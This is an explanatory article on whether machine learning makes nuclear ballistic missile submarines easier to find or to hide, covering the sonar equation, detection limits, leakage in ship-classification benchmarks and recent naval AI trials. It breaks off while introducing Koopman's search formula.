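# Machine learning in undersea detection: does it favour hiders or finders?

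## How submarines hide, how they are found, and why it matters for nuclear deterrence

A ballistic missile submarine carries long-range nuclear missiles and launches them from under water. The nuclear-powered kind is called an SSBN. Six states operate SSBNs: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China and India (Andrade Santos, 2026, *Undersea Warfare in the 21st Century*). An SSBN on patrol stays submerged, moves slowly and makes as little noise as it can, because its safety depends on its location staying secret.

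Machine learning, in which a program learns its rules from data instead of following a programmer's instructions, could make submarines easier or harder to find. Navies can use it to pick fainter sounds out of a noisy sea, but also to design quieter boats and more convincing decoys. Analysts disagree about which use will matter more, and the answer is important because nuclear powers rely on submarines to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

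### What an SSBN is for

Most submarines have several jobs. Nuclear-powered attack submarines (SSNs), for example, sink ships, strike targets on land, gather intelligence and hunt other submarines. A nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarine (SSBN) has one job, which the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Columbia (SSBN-826) Class Ballistic Missile Submarine Program* (2025) describes as remaining hidden at sea with its missiles. This gives its owner a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack.

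Nuclear deterrence depends on a state expecting that a nuclear attack will bring one in return. A state stops expecting this if it can destroy all of its opponent's weapons first. Even a state with thousands of bombs and missiles cannot retaliate if an enemy finds and destroys them all at once, as Mendenhall (2018) points out in *Fluid Foundations*. An enemy with good satellites can find missile silos, because they don't move, and bombers, because they need airfields. It can also find submarines in port or on the surface, but this kind of surveillance mostly stops working once an SSBN dives.

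The United States relies heavily on its 14 SSBNs, which carry about 70% of its deployed nuclear warheads, according to testimony by the admiral who runs the Navy's submarine missile programmes (Wolfe, 2026, *FY 2027 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*). Each boat can carry 20 missiles, and each missile can carry several warheads, so a single surviving submarine could still do enormous damage. In its 2018 review of nuclear policy, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon described SSBNs on patrol as "at present, virtually undetectable" and promised to hedge against advances in anti-submarine warfare.

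Anti-submarine warfare (ASW) means finding, tracking and destroying submarines, and navies mostly practise it to protect their ships. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, calls it "strategic ASW" when the targets are SSBNs. A warship escorting a convoy succeeds if it scares a submarine away, but scaring an SSBN away does not count as success in strategic ASW, because the SSBN still has its missiles.

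### Why hunters listen

Cameras and radar are little use for finding submerged submarines because light travels only tens of metres through seawater and most radio waves die out within millimetres. Even very low-frequency radio waves reach only about ten metres down. A submarine also distorts the Earth's magnetic field, but the distortion shrinks with the cube of distance and fades out within several hundred metres. These figures come from an old US Navy textbook chapter hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, and magnetic sensors have improved since it was written. Even so, sound travels much farther, and in deep water a ship's low-frequency noise can carry for thousands of kilometres.

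Sonar, the use of sound to find things under water, is either passive or active. Passive sonar only listens. Its underwater microphones (hydrophones) pick up noise from a submarine's propeller and from the machinery that turns reactor heat into motion. This doesn't give the listener away, but a single passive sensor normally shows only the submarine's direction, not its distance.

Active sonar emits a pulse of sound and listens for the echo. Sound travels at about 1,500 metres a second in seawater, so an echo that returns after ten seconds came from an object about 7.5 km away. Active sonar works even against a silent target, and Stefanick notes that it has become more important as submarines have grown quieter. But the pulse weakens on the way to the target and again on the way back, so the target receives a stronger signal than the sonar does. An SSBN can therefore usually hear an active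 sonar from much further away than the sonar can detect the SSBN, and has time to leave.

Passive detection ranges against modern submarines can be very short. Andrade Santos describes a fall from several kilometres to hundreds of metres. In 2009 the British and French ballistic missile submarines HMS Vanguard and Le Triomphant collided in the Atlantic.

### The sonar equation

Acousticians measure sound in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale of ratios. An increase of 10 dB multiplies power by ten, 20 dB by a hundred, and 3 dB by about two. Two 30 dB sources together make 33 dB, not 60. Levels are measured relative to a reference, which by convention is different for water and air, so 120 dB under water is much quieter than 120 dB at a rock concert.

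Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which lets engineers write the whole problem of hearing a submarine as a sum. The passive sonar equation is

SE = SL − TL − (NL − AG) − DT

with every term in decibels:

- SL, the source level, is the loudness of the submarine at a distance of one metre.
- TL, the transmission loss, is how much the sound weakens on its way to the listener.
- NL is the ambient noise level at the listener: waves, shipping, snapping shrimp, and the listener's own machinery.
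- AG, the array gain, is the noise that a listener shuts out by combining many hydrophones so that they favour one direction.
- DT, the detection threshold, is the signal-to-noise ratio that the operator or algorithm needs in order to call a detection.
- SE, the signal excess, is what remains. Above zero, detection is likely.

Engineers commonly set the detection threshold so that a signal excess of zero corresponds to a 50% chance of detecting a target that is present. The chance rises smoothly as signal excess increases, because the submarine's noise and the background noise both fluctuate. *Passive Sonar Sensor Placement for Undersea Surveillance* (2025), for example, treats both as random quantities.

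The hider controls its source level, and can influence transmission loss and noise level by choosing where and how deep to patrol. The finder can build longer arrays to raise array gain, or get closer to reduce transmission loss. A better detection algorithm mostly lowers the detection threshold, because that term covers everything that happens after the sound reaches the hydrophones.

Signal processing can greatly improve detection when the receiver knows what pattern to look for. Discovery of Sound in the Sea's *Sonar Equation Example*, from an educational project at the University of Rhode Island, works through an experiment that sent 75 Hz sound from a seamount off California to receivers 3,000 km away near Hawaii to measure ocean temperature. The source level was 195 dB, the transmission loss 103 dB and the noise 91 dB, with no array gain. That left the signal just 1 dB above the noise,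 too weak to use. Signal processing then added about 46 dB, a factor of roughly 40,000 in power. The scientists had designed the signal themselves and transmitted it for 20 minutes, so their receivers could search for a known pattern. A submarine hunter can't expect anything like that gain, because an SSBN's designers try to leave no such pattern.

### From decibels to kilometres

How far away a hunter can hear a submarine depends on how sound spreads. In deep water, close to the source, sound spreads over the surface of a growing sphere. The sphere's area grows with the square of the range R, so intensity falls as 1/R², and the transmission loss in decibels is 20 log₁₀ R, with R in metres. Doubling the range adds 20 log₁₀ 2, or about 6 dB.

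Further out, the sound meets the surface and the seabed and can then spread only sideways, over the wall of a growing cylinder. The wall's area is proportional to R, so the loss is 10 log R, and doubling the range adds only 3 dB of loss. Sound that enters certain layers of the ocean spreads the same way. The table gives the factor by which detection range grows for each gain in decibels, ignoring absorption.

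| Gain | Spherical spreading | Cylindrical spreading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dB | 1.12 | 1.26 |
| 3 dB | 1.4 | 2 |
| 6 dB | 2 | 4 |
| 10 dB | 3.2 | 10 |
| 20 dB | 10 | 100 |

A hypothetical submarine radiates 120 dB in a narrow frequency band. The noise is 68 dB, roughly the value in the Federation of American Scientists chapter for 300 Hz in a shipping lane with six-foot seas. If the hunter has 20 dB of array gain and a detection threshold of 6 dB, signal excess reaches zero when the transmission loss is 120 − 68 + 20 − 6 = 66 dB, which happens at about 2 km under spherical spreading.

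If the submarine becomes 6 dB quieter, the detection range falls from 2 km to 1 km. If instead the hunter gets an algorithm that needs 6 dB less signal, the range rises to 4 km. With both changes, it stays at 2 km. Because a decibel of quieting exactly cancels a decibel of better detection, the contest between hiders and finders depends largely on which side can add decibels faster and more cheaply.

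The same gain in decibels extends detection range more when that range is already long. A 6 dB gain doubles a range of 500 metres, where sound usually spreads spherically, but can quadruple a range of 50 km. Detection ranges against the quietest submarines are usually short, so hunters can expect only the doubling.

Both rules are rough, mainly because sound bends towards water where it travels more slowly. If the temperature drops by 2°C or more over the top ten metres, sound from a source near the surface curves downwards and leaves a "shadow zone" beyond about a kilometre, where a listener hears almost nothing. Submarine commanders deliberately use these zones. In the deep ocean, the sound may return to the surface about 50 km out, fade, and return again another 50 km on, so a hunter can hear a submarine at 50 km but miss it at 20 km.

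### Misses and false alarms

A detector can fail by missing a submarine that is there or by reporting one that isn't. The second error is a false alarm. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. For one common case, the formula in Discovery of Sound in the Sea's *Detection Threshold for Sonar* makes the trade explicit:

p(D) = p(FA)^(1/(1+SNR))

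Here p(D) is the probability of detecting a target that is present, p(FA) is the probability of a false alarm on any one decision, and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio after processing, expressed as a ratio, not in decibels. With a signal ten times as strong as the noise, the detector finds the target 28% of the time if the false alarm probability is one in a million, and 53% of the time if it is one in a thousand.

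Stefanick estimates that a sensor searching a large area decides thousands or millions of times an hour whether a submarine is present. Almost all of these decisions concern empty water. At a million decisions an hour, a false alarm rate of one in a million produces one false alarm an hour, but a rate of one in a thousand produces a thousand, and somebody has to check them. A hunter with that many false alarms has to turn the sensitivity down and accept missing faint submarines.

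A detector that catches more submarines is therefore not necessarily better, because it may only have a lower threshold for raising an alarm. At the same false alarm rate, a better detector catches more submarines, or the same number from weaker signals. In the example, a signal a hundred times as strong as the noise would give 87% detection at the original false alarm rate of one in a million. A real improvement in the algorithm has the same effect as a stronger signal, so it is counted as a reduction in DT, in decibels.

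### From a detection to a track

Detection is only the start. The hunter must also localise the contact, identify it, and track it until somebody decides whether to attack.

Localising a submarine is hard because passive sonar mainly gives its direction. The listener has to move and take bearings from several positions, or combine several sensors. At its peak, SOSUS, the US network of listening arrays on the seabed, could place a submarine within a radius of about 97 km, according to Andrade Santos. Aircraft then had to search an area of about 30,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Belgium.

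Identification means deciding what made the noise, which could be a whale, a merchant ship, a decoy, or the wrong submarine. Andrade Santos reports that passive sonar cannot reliably distinguish SSBNs from non-nuclear boats. Misidentification matters much more in strategic ASW, where attacking the wrong contact wastes a weapon and warns the real target.

Tracking a submarine means keeping the estimate of its position current. An SSBN moving at five knots covers about 220 km in a day, so a day-old position, however precise, only places the boat within a circle of that radius. The hunter needs fresh contacts and has to work out which belong to which boat. False alarms also complicate tracking, because a few of them in a plausible order look just like a submarine's track.

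All four steps have to work. If each succeeds four times in five, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds about 41% of the time. The hider can target whichever step is weakest. The United States relies mainly on making detection impractical by sending very quiet boats into very large oceans. Russia and China, whose boats are easier to hear and whose ports are easier to watch, also keep their boats in defended waters near home, where a hunter that finds an SSBN may not survive long enough to follow it.

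### What "favouring finders" means

For deterrence, a technology favours finders if it raises the chance of locating all of a state's SSBNs within a useful time, even after the hider has responded.

SSBNs exist to ensure nuclear retaliation, so an attacker trying to prevent it must find all of them. An attacker that finds and destroys nine out of ten removes most of the warheads but still faces retaliation from the tenth. Finding a single submarine, in a trial or even at sea, is therefore weak evidence that an attacker could find the whole fleet.

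An attacker needs to know where all the submarines are at the same time. Finding one in March and another in June is not enough, because the first will have moved by June.

People most easily forget that hiders respond. A new detection method is first used against submarines that have not adapted to it, but navies that learn of it can quieten their boats, use decoys, or patrol somewhere else. Whether the method favours finders depends on how well they can detect submarines after those changes, and hiders may be using machine learning too. A technology that raises detection ranges for a few years and then provokes a cheap countermeasure does not favour finders for long, though those years could matter a great deal if a crisis fell within them.

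Some analysts, including Mendenhall, think "transparent oceans", in which navies can routinely find and track submerged submarines, are plausible. Others, including Stefanick and Sanchez (2026) in *Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'*, expect SSBNs to remain secure for decades.

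## What machine learning adds to listening for submarines

Machine learning helps passive sonar mainly by lowering the detection threshold. Its value depends on how many decibels it lowers the threshold by, and on whether that gain holds at sea against a submarine that nobody has recorded before. The gain has a theoretical limit. Experiments so far suggest that a gain of a few decibels is possible, and that published accuracy figures above 95% mostly reflect easy tests.

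### From hydrophones to a decision

A passive sonar uses an array of hydrophones mounted on a ship's hull, towed behind it on a cable, or laid on the seabed. Sound from a distant source reaches each hydrophone at a slightly different moment. If two hydrophones are a metre apart and the sound travels along the line between them, the delay is about two-thirds of a millisecond.

Beamforming uses these delays. A computer assumes a direction, shifts each recording by the delay expected for that direction, and adds the recordings. Sound from the assumed direction builds up, while noise from elsewhere partly cancels. With 32 hydrophones and noise that is independent at each one, the gain is 10 log₁₀ 32, or about 15 dB. Repeating this for every direction gives a chart of sound power against bearing. Adaptive beamformers also adjust the weight of each hydrophone to suppress loud interference, such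 as a merchant ship on another bearing.

The computer then splits the sound into frequencies with a Fourier transform and plots them against time. Sonar operators call the low-frequency version a LOFAR display (low-frequency analysis and recording). Pumps, turbines and gears turn at steady speeds, so they appear on the display as thin lines. Analysing the sound in two-second slices can separate tones 0.5 Hz apart. Half-second slices follow quick changes better, but tones must be at least 2 Hz apart to be separated.

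Propellers need a different treatment because they make a broadband hiss that grows louder and softer as each blade passes through the uneven flow behind the hull. DEMON analysis (detection of envelope modulation on noise) extracts the curve of the hiss's loudness over time and takes its Fourier transform. A five-bladed propeller turning twice a second produces peaks at 2 Hz and 10 Hz, which reveal the shaft speed and the number of blades. A submarine moving slowly at depth makes far less of this hiss than a merchant ship.

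At the end of the chain, a detector raises an alarm when the power in one direction exceeds the power in neighbouring directions and recent moments by some margin. Engineers call this a constant false alarm rate detector because the margin adapts to the background. Operators then study the displays, listen, and decide what the contact is.

| Step | Usual method | What a network can replace |
|---|---|---|
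| Hydrophone array | Hardware | Nothing |
| Beamforming | Delay and add, with weights calculated from the noise | The estimate of bearing |
| Time-frequency picture | Fourier transform, LOFAR and DEMON displays | The choice of features to measure |
| Detection | Alarm when power stands out from its surroundings | The rule for raising an alarm |
| Classification | Operator, or a simple classifier fed with measured features | The classifier and much of the operator's first look |

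Neural networks have changed classification the most. According to *ONCship* (Cao, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), older systems measured features that experts had chosen, such as LOFAR lines and DEMON peaks, and passed them to a conventional classifier. Newer systems take in the whole time-frequency picture and fit their own features to the training data. Some systems combine the two approaches, such as the network in *Modulation Feature Enhancement with a Multi-Stage Attention Network* (2026), which works on DEMON spectra.

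Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Evidence*, used machine learning in most of the processing chain. They kept a conventional adaptive beamformer and trained separate branches of a network to estimate a target's bearing, decide whether it was present, and pick out its tones. A large language model then combined these outputs with information about the sea and wrote a report giving the target's bearing, range and tones, with a confidence score for each tone.

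Turning sound into a picture also discards information, which cannot improve the best possible detector and may make it worse. A spectrogram usually drops the phase of the sound, meaning where each wave is in its cycle. Kitware's *Advancing Undersea Soundscape Awareness* (2025), a software company's account of its work for the US military, describes networks that keep the phase by working on the raw waveform.

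### The best possible detector

Suppose a sonar has recorded a stretch of sound, x. Either x is background noise, or it is background noise plus a submarine. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the recording is under each explanation:

Λ(x) = p(x | submarine) / p(x | no submarine)

In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that a detector that raises an alarm whenever Λ(x) exceeds a fixed value finds at least as many targets as any other detector with the same false alarm probability. Each recording that triggers an alarm adds to the false alarm probability according to how often it occurs with no submarine present, and to the detection probability according to how often it occurs when there is one. For a fixed false alarm probability, a detector does best by raising alarms on the recordings that add the most to detection relative to false alarms, which are those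 with the highest Λ.

A network trained on labelled examples estimates the probability that a recording contains a submarine, and this probability increases with the likelihood ratio Λ. With enough representative data, a flexible network performs nearly as well as the likelihood-ratio test. No network can do better than that test, however large, so learning can at most close the gap between present processing and the optimum.

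The gap exists because nobody knows the two probabilities exactly. Conventional detectors often assume that noise is steady and follows a bell curve, but real ocean noise comes in bursts and reaches neighbouring hydrophones together. A model fitted to real noise can correct these errors. The gain is largest where the old assumptions were least accurate, such as in shallow and busy water.

The ceiling applies to a given recording. More hydrophones, a longer recording or a closer approach all raise it. Knowing the target also raises it, because a hunter who knows which tones a particular boat makes can look for those tones alone instead of allowing for every possible pattern.

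### What happens as the signature fades

As a submarine gets quieter, recordings made with it present become more like recordings made without it. Statisticians measure the difference between the two kinds of recording with the total variation distance, V. It is the largest gap between any event's probability when a submarine is present and that same event's probability when none is. V runs from 0, when the two kinds of recording are statistically identical, to 1, when they never overlap.

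An alarm is an event, so every detector satisfies

p(D) − p(FA) ≤ V

Plotting the detection probability, p(D), against the false alarm probability, p(FA), for every setting of the threshold gives a detection curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a random recording with a submarine than to a random recording without one. Guessing gives 0.5. Because the curve can never rise more than V above the guessing line, nor above 1, the area obeys

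AUC ≤ 1/2 + V − V²/2

Let V be the total variation distance between the distributions of recorded sound with and without a submarine present. The area under a detector's ROC curve can't exceed 0.875 when V is 0.5, or 0.595 when V is 0.1. It matters more to a hunter that the probability of detection can't exceed the probability of a false alarm by more than V. If V is 0.1 and the hunter tolerates one false alarm in a million decisions, no detector can find the submarine more than about 10% of the time.

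The hunter's main way out is to listen for longer, since V grows with the length of the recording. For a weak broadband hiss in steady noise of known level, the likelihood-ratio test simply measures energy. Its detectability, the average rise in measured energy divided by the random scatter of that measurement, is approximately

d = (S/N) × √(B × T)

S/N is the signal-to-noise ratio (not in decibels), B is the bandwidth in hertz and T is the listening time in seconds. A recording contains about B × T independent samples of the noise, and averaging them reduces the scatter by a factor of √(B × T). A d of 5 gives about a 60% chance of detection at a false alarm rate of one in a million.

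If S/N is 0.1 and the bandwidth is 100 Hz, the hunter reaches d = 5 after 25 seconds. If the submarine becomes 10 dB quieter, S/N falls to 0.01 and the hunter needs 100 times as long, or 42 minutes. Another 10 dB of quieting increases this to almost three days. If the hunter still listens for only 25 seconds, the first 10 dB cuts the chance of detection from 60% to about one in 100,000. No network can do better, because measuring the energy is already the best possible test in this example.

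Quieting adds less to the listening time needed when the signal is a perfectly steady tone. A longer recording concentrates the tone into a narrower slice of frequency, so listening ten times as long is enough to offset 10 dB of quieting. But tones from real machinery drift in frequency, and submarine designers work hard to remove them.

Long listening also has practical limits. At five knots a submarine covers more than 6 km in 42 minutes, so it may move out of range while the hunter is still listening. Stefanick adds that random changes in how the ocean carries sound reduce the benefit of combining data over long periods. A signal at S/N = 0.01 also raises the total power by only 0.04 dB, so a hunter who doesn't know the noise level to within that amount can't distinguish the signal from a slightly noisier sea. Learned models of the noise could help with that distinction, but not with the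 square-root law.

### How many decibels has learning gained?

*Broadband Passive Sonar Track-Before-Detect Using Raw Acoustic Data* (Bossér, Lundberg Nordenvaad and colleagues, 2024) measured the gain from a better noise model. Ordinary systems detect first and then link the detections into a track, so they lose any signal from the target that falls below the alarm threshold. The researchers instead kept the raw hydrophone data and accumulated evidence for possible tracks before deciding whether a target was there. In theory this gains about 6 dB, but errors in the noise model easily produce false tracks.

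They therefore fitted a noise model to recordings with no target present. It predicts the noise on eight hydrophones from the previous 14 samples, and subtracting the prediction leaves a flatter background. The model is a statistical regression, not a neural network, but its parameters also come from data. To compare the systems fairly, the researchers set each one to the highest sensitivity that produced no false tracks on target-free data.

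In simulation, the standard system detected the target at a signal-to-noise ratio of −5 dB and the new one at −9 dB, a gain of 4 dB. The team then tried both on an underwater drone moving at about 12 knots in the Stockholm archipelago, in 30 to 45 metres of water. The detection range rose from 250 to 390 metres. Under spherical spreading, that increase corresponds to 3.9 dB, which is close to the simulated gain.

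A gain of 4 dB is useful because it widens the strip of sea that a searcher covers. Without it, the searcher would have to listen about six times as long to get the same improvement. But the trial involved one run at one site, and even the longer range was under 400 metres. A submarine that became 4 dB quieter would cancel the gain. The result fits Sanchez's view that AI brings gradual rather than revolutionary improvements to sonar.

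Some published results look far more dramatic. Li and colleagues reported reliable detection of simulated targets as faint as −30 dB, a thousandth of the noise power at each hydrophone. Each test used 32 hydrophones and 120 seconds of sound. If the noise is independent between hydrophones, the array multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by 32, and two minutes of sound with a bandwidth of about 800 Hz multiplies it by another 310. That gives d of about 10, so a simple energy measurement would also detect the target easily. Detection at −30 dB therefore reflects the size of the array and the length of the recording, and is little evidence of what the network adds.

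The simulation also left out much of what makes submarines hard to find. Sound travelled at a constant 1,500 metres a second, so refraction created no shadow zones, and the source and the array sat at the same depth. The test targets were new, but they came from the same 96 positions as the training targets. Li and colleagues also ran a harder set of tests with noise recorded at sea, which covered frequencies up to 250 Hz.

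Whales allow a more realistic test, because biologists have published long recordings full of faint calls. Jean-Labadye, Farrugia and colleagues (2026), in *Do bioacoustic foundation models hear through the noise?*, used recordings from a hydrophone moored off the Kerguelen Plateau in the Southern Ocean. They trained a simple classifier on top of each of four foundation models, which are large networks pre-trained on varied data for reuse on many tasks, to detect blue and fin whales. They sorted the calls into three groups by signal-to-noise ratio. The test sets had far more clips without calls than with them, as a real deployment would.

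The measure was average precision, the share of alarms that are real, averaged across threshold settings. A detector trained on strong calls scored 0.42 on strong calls and 0.09 on faint ones, where random guessing would have scored about 0.06. Training on faint calls raised the score on them to only 0.12. The choice of model mattered less than half as much as the strength of the calls.

Some of that collapse may come from labelling errors, because human annotators also miss faint calls, and a detector that correctly flags one is then scored as raising a false alarm. The pre-trained networks also stayed fixed, so fully retraining them might help. Still, the theory predicts this pattern, and it appeared in models that developers promote for their ability to generalise.

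### Recognising ships

Most public research on machine learning for sonar trains networks to classify ships already known to be present, rather than to detect them. The two dominant datasets contain no submarines. ShipsEar has about three hours of recordings of 11 vessel types, made near the port of Vigo in Spain. DeepShip has 47 hours of recordings of 265 cargo ships, passenger ships, tankers and tugs in the Strait of Georgia in Canada.

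The best scores for classifying vessels look almost perfect. In *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification*, Soti, Sone and colleagues (2026) reached 99.1% accuracy on ShipsEar with a small network, and list published results of 94.6% and 97.5% on DeepShip. They distrusted the 99.1% figure because their version of ShipsEar came as five-second clips with no record of which clips belong together, so clips from one passage of a ship could be in both the training and test sets.

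Two clips taken seconds apart share the same ship, water, weather and hydrophone, so a network can score well by matching a test clip to one it saw in training. Researchers call this leakage. When Soti and colleagues split the DeepShip data so that no recording appeared in both the training and test sets, their best macro F1 score was 0.72. This measure balances missed and mistaken identifications across classes and has a maximum of 1. They also rebuilt a published model with a reported accuracy of 95.1%. Their copy reached 99.5% on its training data but 62.1% on recordings it hadn't seen, although the original paper left out some details needed to copy the model exactly.

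Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026), in *UniqueShip*, measured the effect of leakage by training the same network on the same data, split in two different ways. One split divided recordings or clips at random, and the other put every recording of a given ship on one side. The random split raised accuracy from 59% to 71% on DeepShip and from 42% to 89% on VTUAD, another Canadian dataset. Across their tests on these two datasets, leakage added between 10 and 48 percentage points.

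| Dataset | What the researchers kept apart | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ShipsEar (5 classes) | Fixed clip split, origin of clips unknown | 99.1% accuracy (Soti and colleagues) |
| ShipsEar (5 classes) | Ships | 76.2% accuracy (Cao and colleagues) |
| DeepShip (4 classes) | Recordings | 0.72 macro F1 (Soti and colleagues) |
| DeepShip (4 classes) | Ships | 69.4% accuracy (Cao and colleagues) |
| UniqueShip (5 classes) | Ships | 66.5% accuracy (Hashemi and colleagues) |

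These networks sort unfamiliar vessels into four or five broad types and get about two-thirds of them right. Guessing would get 20% to 25% right, so the networks do learn something general about ships. But the recordings are of noisy surface ships within about 2 km of the hydrophone, and a modern submarine is tens of decibels quieter.

Leakage can be useful to a navy that wants to recognise a particular submarine it has recorded before, because the model then needs to memorise individual boats. Cao and colleagues tested this with 50 ships, using recordings from voyages at least six hours apart. Their network named the right ship 53% of the time, against 2% by chance, and ranked it in the top five about 70% of the time. This suggests that ships have recognisable acoustic signatures. The method works only for ships already in the library, and a submarine's signature can change when its crew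 runs different machinery or after a refit.

Machine learning can also estimate a ship's position from passive sonar, which usually gives only a direction. Sound from a ship reaches an array along several paths, creating a pattern that depends on the ship's distance. The classical technique, matched-field processing, calculates the pattern for each possible position and looks for the best match, which requires an accurate model of the water and seabed. A neural network can instead learn from examples how the pattern relates to position.

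Researchers trained a neural network to locate cargo ships from sound recorded by 28 hydrophones off California, using the ships' satellite positions as training labels. Intagliata's *Computers Learn to Use Sound to Find Ships* reports that the network placed ships to within a couple of hundred metres at ranges of up to 10 km. Bob Headrick of the US Office of Naval Research told Intagliata that the data were relatively simple compared with what submarines face, but he thought a program might eventually beat a trained operator. The method also needs training sounds from known positions in the same waters. Cargo ships provide these for free at the surface, but a submarine at depth produces a different sound pattern.

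### Too few submarines to learn from

Researchers can label ship recordings easily because most large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio. Cao and colleagues used these broadcasts to turn 20,000 hours of Canadian recordings into a 4,521-hour corpus, the largest of the public datasets they list. It contains about 659 hours of tugs and 11 hours of military vessels. Submerged submarines make no such broadcasts, so there is no comparable source of labels for them.

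Navies record foreign submarines, usually by following them, and keep the recordings secret, so their classifiers may be better than public ones. But their recordings still lack variety. Hashemi and colleagues found that doubling the number of different ships in the training data added about 2.5 percentage points of accuracy, while doubling the hours of sound added only about one. Stefanick counted 11 Russian SSBNs in two main classes, so a navy that follows them for longer records more hours of sound but no additional boats. The newest and quietest class, which matters most, also has the fewest recordings.

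Domain shift makes the shortage worse. The sea alters a submarine's sound before it reaches a hydrophone, in ways that depend on temperature, salinity, depth and the seabed. A network trained on recordings from one sea in winter learns the sound as altered by those conditions. In summer, a warm surface layer can bend the same sound away from the hydrophone or change which tones arrive strongest. The sound a submarine makes also changes with its speed.

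Small experiments suggest that detectors work best when their training data resembles the conditions in which they are used. When Cao and colleagues added training data to DeepShip from the same hydrophone stations, the accuracy of one network rose from 65.6% to 68.2%. Data from other stations raised it only to 66.0%. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so they are weak evidence by themselves. Jean-Labadye and colleagues found a clearer effect in whale recordings, where detectors did best when the training and test calls had similar noise levels. A navy can't rely on such a match, because it doesn't know in advance how noisy the sea will be. New targets are also common. *The Computation of Generalized Embeddings for Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (2025) reports a test that trained on older DeepShip recordings and tested on later ones, in which almost 60%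 of the test samples came from ships absent from the training data.

Researchers have tried several remedies, including simulation, which supplies as many examples as needed, with exact labels. Li and colleagues combined tones, broadband noise and propeller modulation, then passed the result through a model of sound travelling over a sloping seabed. A network trained on such data learns the assumptions about submarines and the sea that were built into the simulator. If those assumptions are wrong about a new boat's tones, more simulated data won't reveal the error.

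In self-supervised learning, the computer hides part of a recording and trains the network to fill it in, so unlabelled archives become usable. A smaller labelled set then adapts the network to a task. Cao and colleagues compared pre-training on 5,000 hours of AudioSet, a general collection of sounds, with pre-training on 3,905 hours of their own ship recordings and on both together. Accuracy on the DeepShip dataset was 61.8% with AudioSet, 61.4% with the ship recordings and 62.5% with both, so thousands of hours of ship recordings made almost no difference. On the smaller ShipsEar dataset, accuracy was 76.2% with both, against 70.4% with AudioSet alone.

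One reason for such small gains is that most ocean recordings contain little worth learning. In *Drowning in Noise*, Bharadwaj, Cornell and colleagues (2026) pre-trained one network on 1,240 hours of unedited marine mammal tapes and another on 30 hours of excerpts that people had selected because they contained calls. With a simple classifier on top, the first network identified 43% of calls correctly and the second 72%. A network pre-trained on AudioSet, which has no marine mammal recordings, reached about 66%. Fully retraining the first two networks on labelled data narrowed the gap between them to between 5 and 12 points, but self-supervision is meant to reduce the need for such labels.

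The result is a problem for submarine hunters, because someone has to find the relevant sounds before the archive becomes useful, and finding the sounds of a quiet submarine is the original detection problem. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to select the useful parts automatically, but their best tool found 40% of the calls while flagging 69% of the recording. *MarineSet* (2026) describes a more carefully curated collection from hydrophones around the United States, and a model trained on it performed about as well as existing ones.

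Physics-informed networks are trained to follow the laws of sound, so they need fewer examples and can't produce impossible answers. Li and colleagues describe one that predicts the sound field from a few pressure measurements and the sound-speed profile. This allows matched-field processing to estimate a target's range without a detailed survey of the seabed. Of these remedies, it deals most directly with domain shift, because a ship can measure the sound speed wherever it is, but it doesn't supply the missing information about what an unfamiliar submarine sounds like.

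### What navies are using

During the multinational Rim of the Pacific (RIMPAC) exercise near Hawaii in July 2026, the US Navy tested SensorMAX, a machine-learning sonar system built by the American arms company Lockheed Martin. Two MH-60R helicopters dropped sonobuoys, floating hydrophones that radio what they pick up to an aircraft. SensorMAX used the sonobuoys' signals to help the crews identify targets (Naval Today, *US Navy trials Lockheed Martin's AI-powered sub hunter*, 2026).

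SensorMAX is designed to be retrained quickly. When operators come across a new sound, they label it, retrain the model on the ground and send a small update to the helicopter over an encrypted link. Lockheed Martin says retraining takes under five minutes and a crew can watch eight sonobuoys at once, twice as many as before, according to *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026).

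These are a vendor's claims about speed and workload. Neither account gives a detection range, a false alarm rate, the type of target, or a comparison with crews using older equipment, so the trial does not show that SensorMAX detects quieter submarines. Fast retraining is a sensible response to domain shift because it lets crews adapt to local conditions during a mission. But an operator must first notice a sound and know what it is, so retraining should help more with finding the same submarine again than with finding a quiet one for the first time.

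Machine learning is more likely to reduce sonar operators' workload than to extend detection range. Skilled operators are scarce, and a neural network that monitors every channel continuously could let a navy use many more sensors. The network wouldn't have to outperform the best operator or approach the theoretical limit of detection, but it would need a low false alarm rate. An adversary can also try to fool it.

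The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, is paying for acoustic foundation models through its MARINA project. Its contractor Kitware pre-trains networks on plentiful land sounds, such as birdsong and speech, adapts them to underwater sound, then shrinks them to run on the limited power of underwater drones and sonobuoys. By April 2025 the company had assembled more than 1,800 hours of audio and planned trials from a research ship. Kitware's account describes the design and its expected benefits but includes no performance measurements.

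UniqueShip, from the same DARPA contract, does report measurements. Its best baseline, an image-recognition network adapted to spectrograms, scored 66.5% on five classes. That score gives the project's foundation models a starting point to beat, but doesn't measure their performance.

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States are working together on similar algorithms under AUKUS, their 2021 security partnership. In December 2023 their defence ministers announced that the three countries would use common AI algorithms on P-8A patrol aircraft to process data from one another's sonobuoys. They said this would speed up the handling of large amounts of data, but gave no figures for detection range or false alarms. If the three navies also share their libraries of submarine sounds, that could ease the shortage of training recordings.

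## Searching for and tracking a whole fleet

To rule out retaliation, an attacker must find every SSBN at once, which is much harder than finding one. Better sonar helps, but any sonar detects only submarines near it, and there is a very large area of sea to search.

Finding every submarine in a fleet is harder than finding one, partly because the probabilities multiply. If a search has a 90% chance of finding any one submarine, and there are five in separate places, the chance of finding all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. To have a 90% chance of finding all five, the search needs about a 98% chance of finding each one.

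### The random-search law

The US Navy's Anti-Submarine Warfare Operations Research Group founded search theory during the Second World War, as *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) recounts. One of its members, the mathematician Bernard Koopman, derived the basic formula:

P = 1 − exp(−W v t / A)

- P is the chance that the searcher has found the target by time t.
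- W is the sweep width, the width of the strip of sea that the moving sensor effectively searches. It is roughly twice the detection range.
- v is the searcher's speed.
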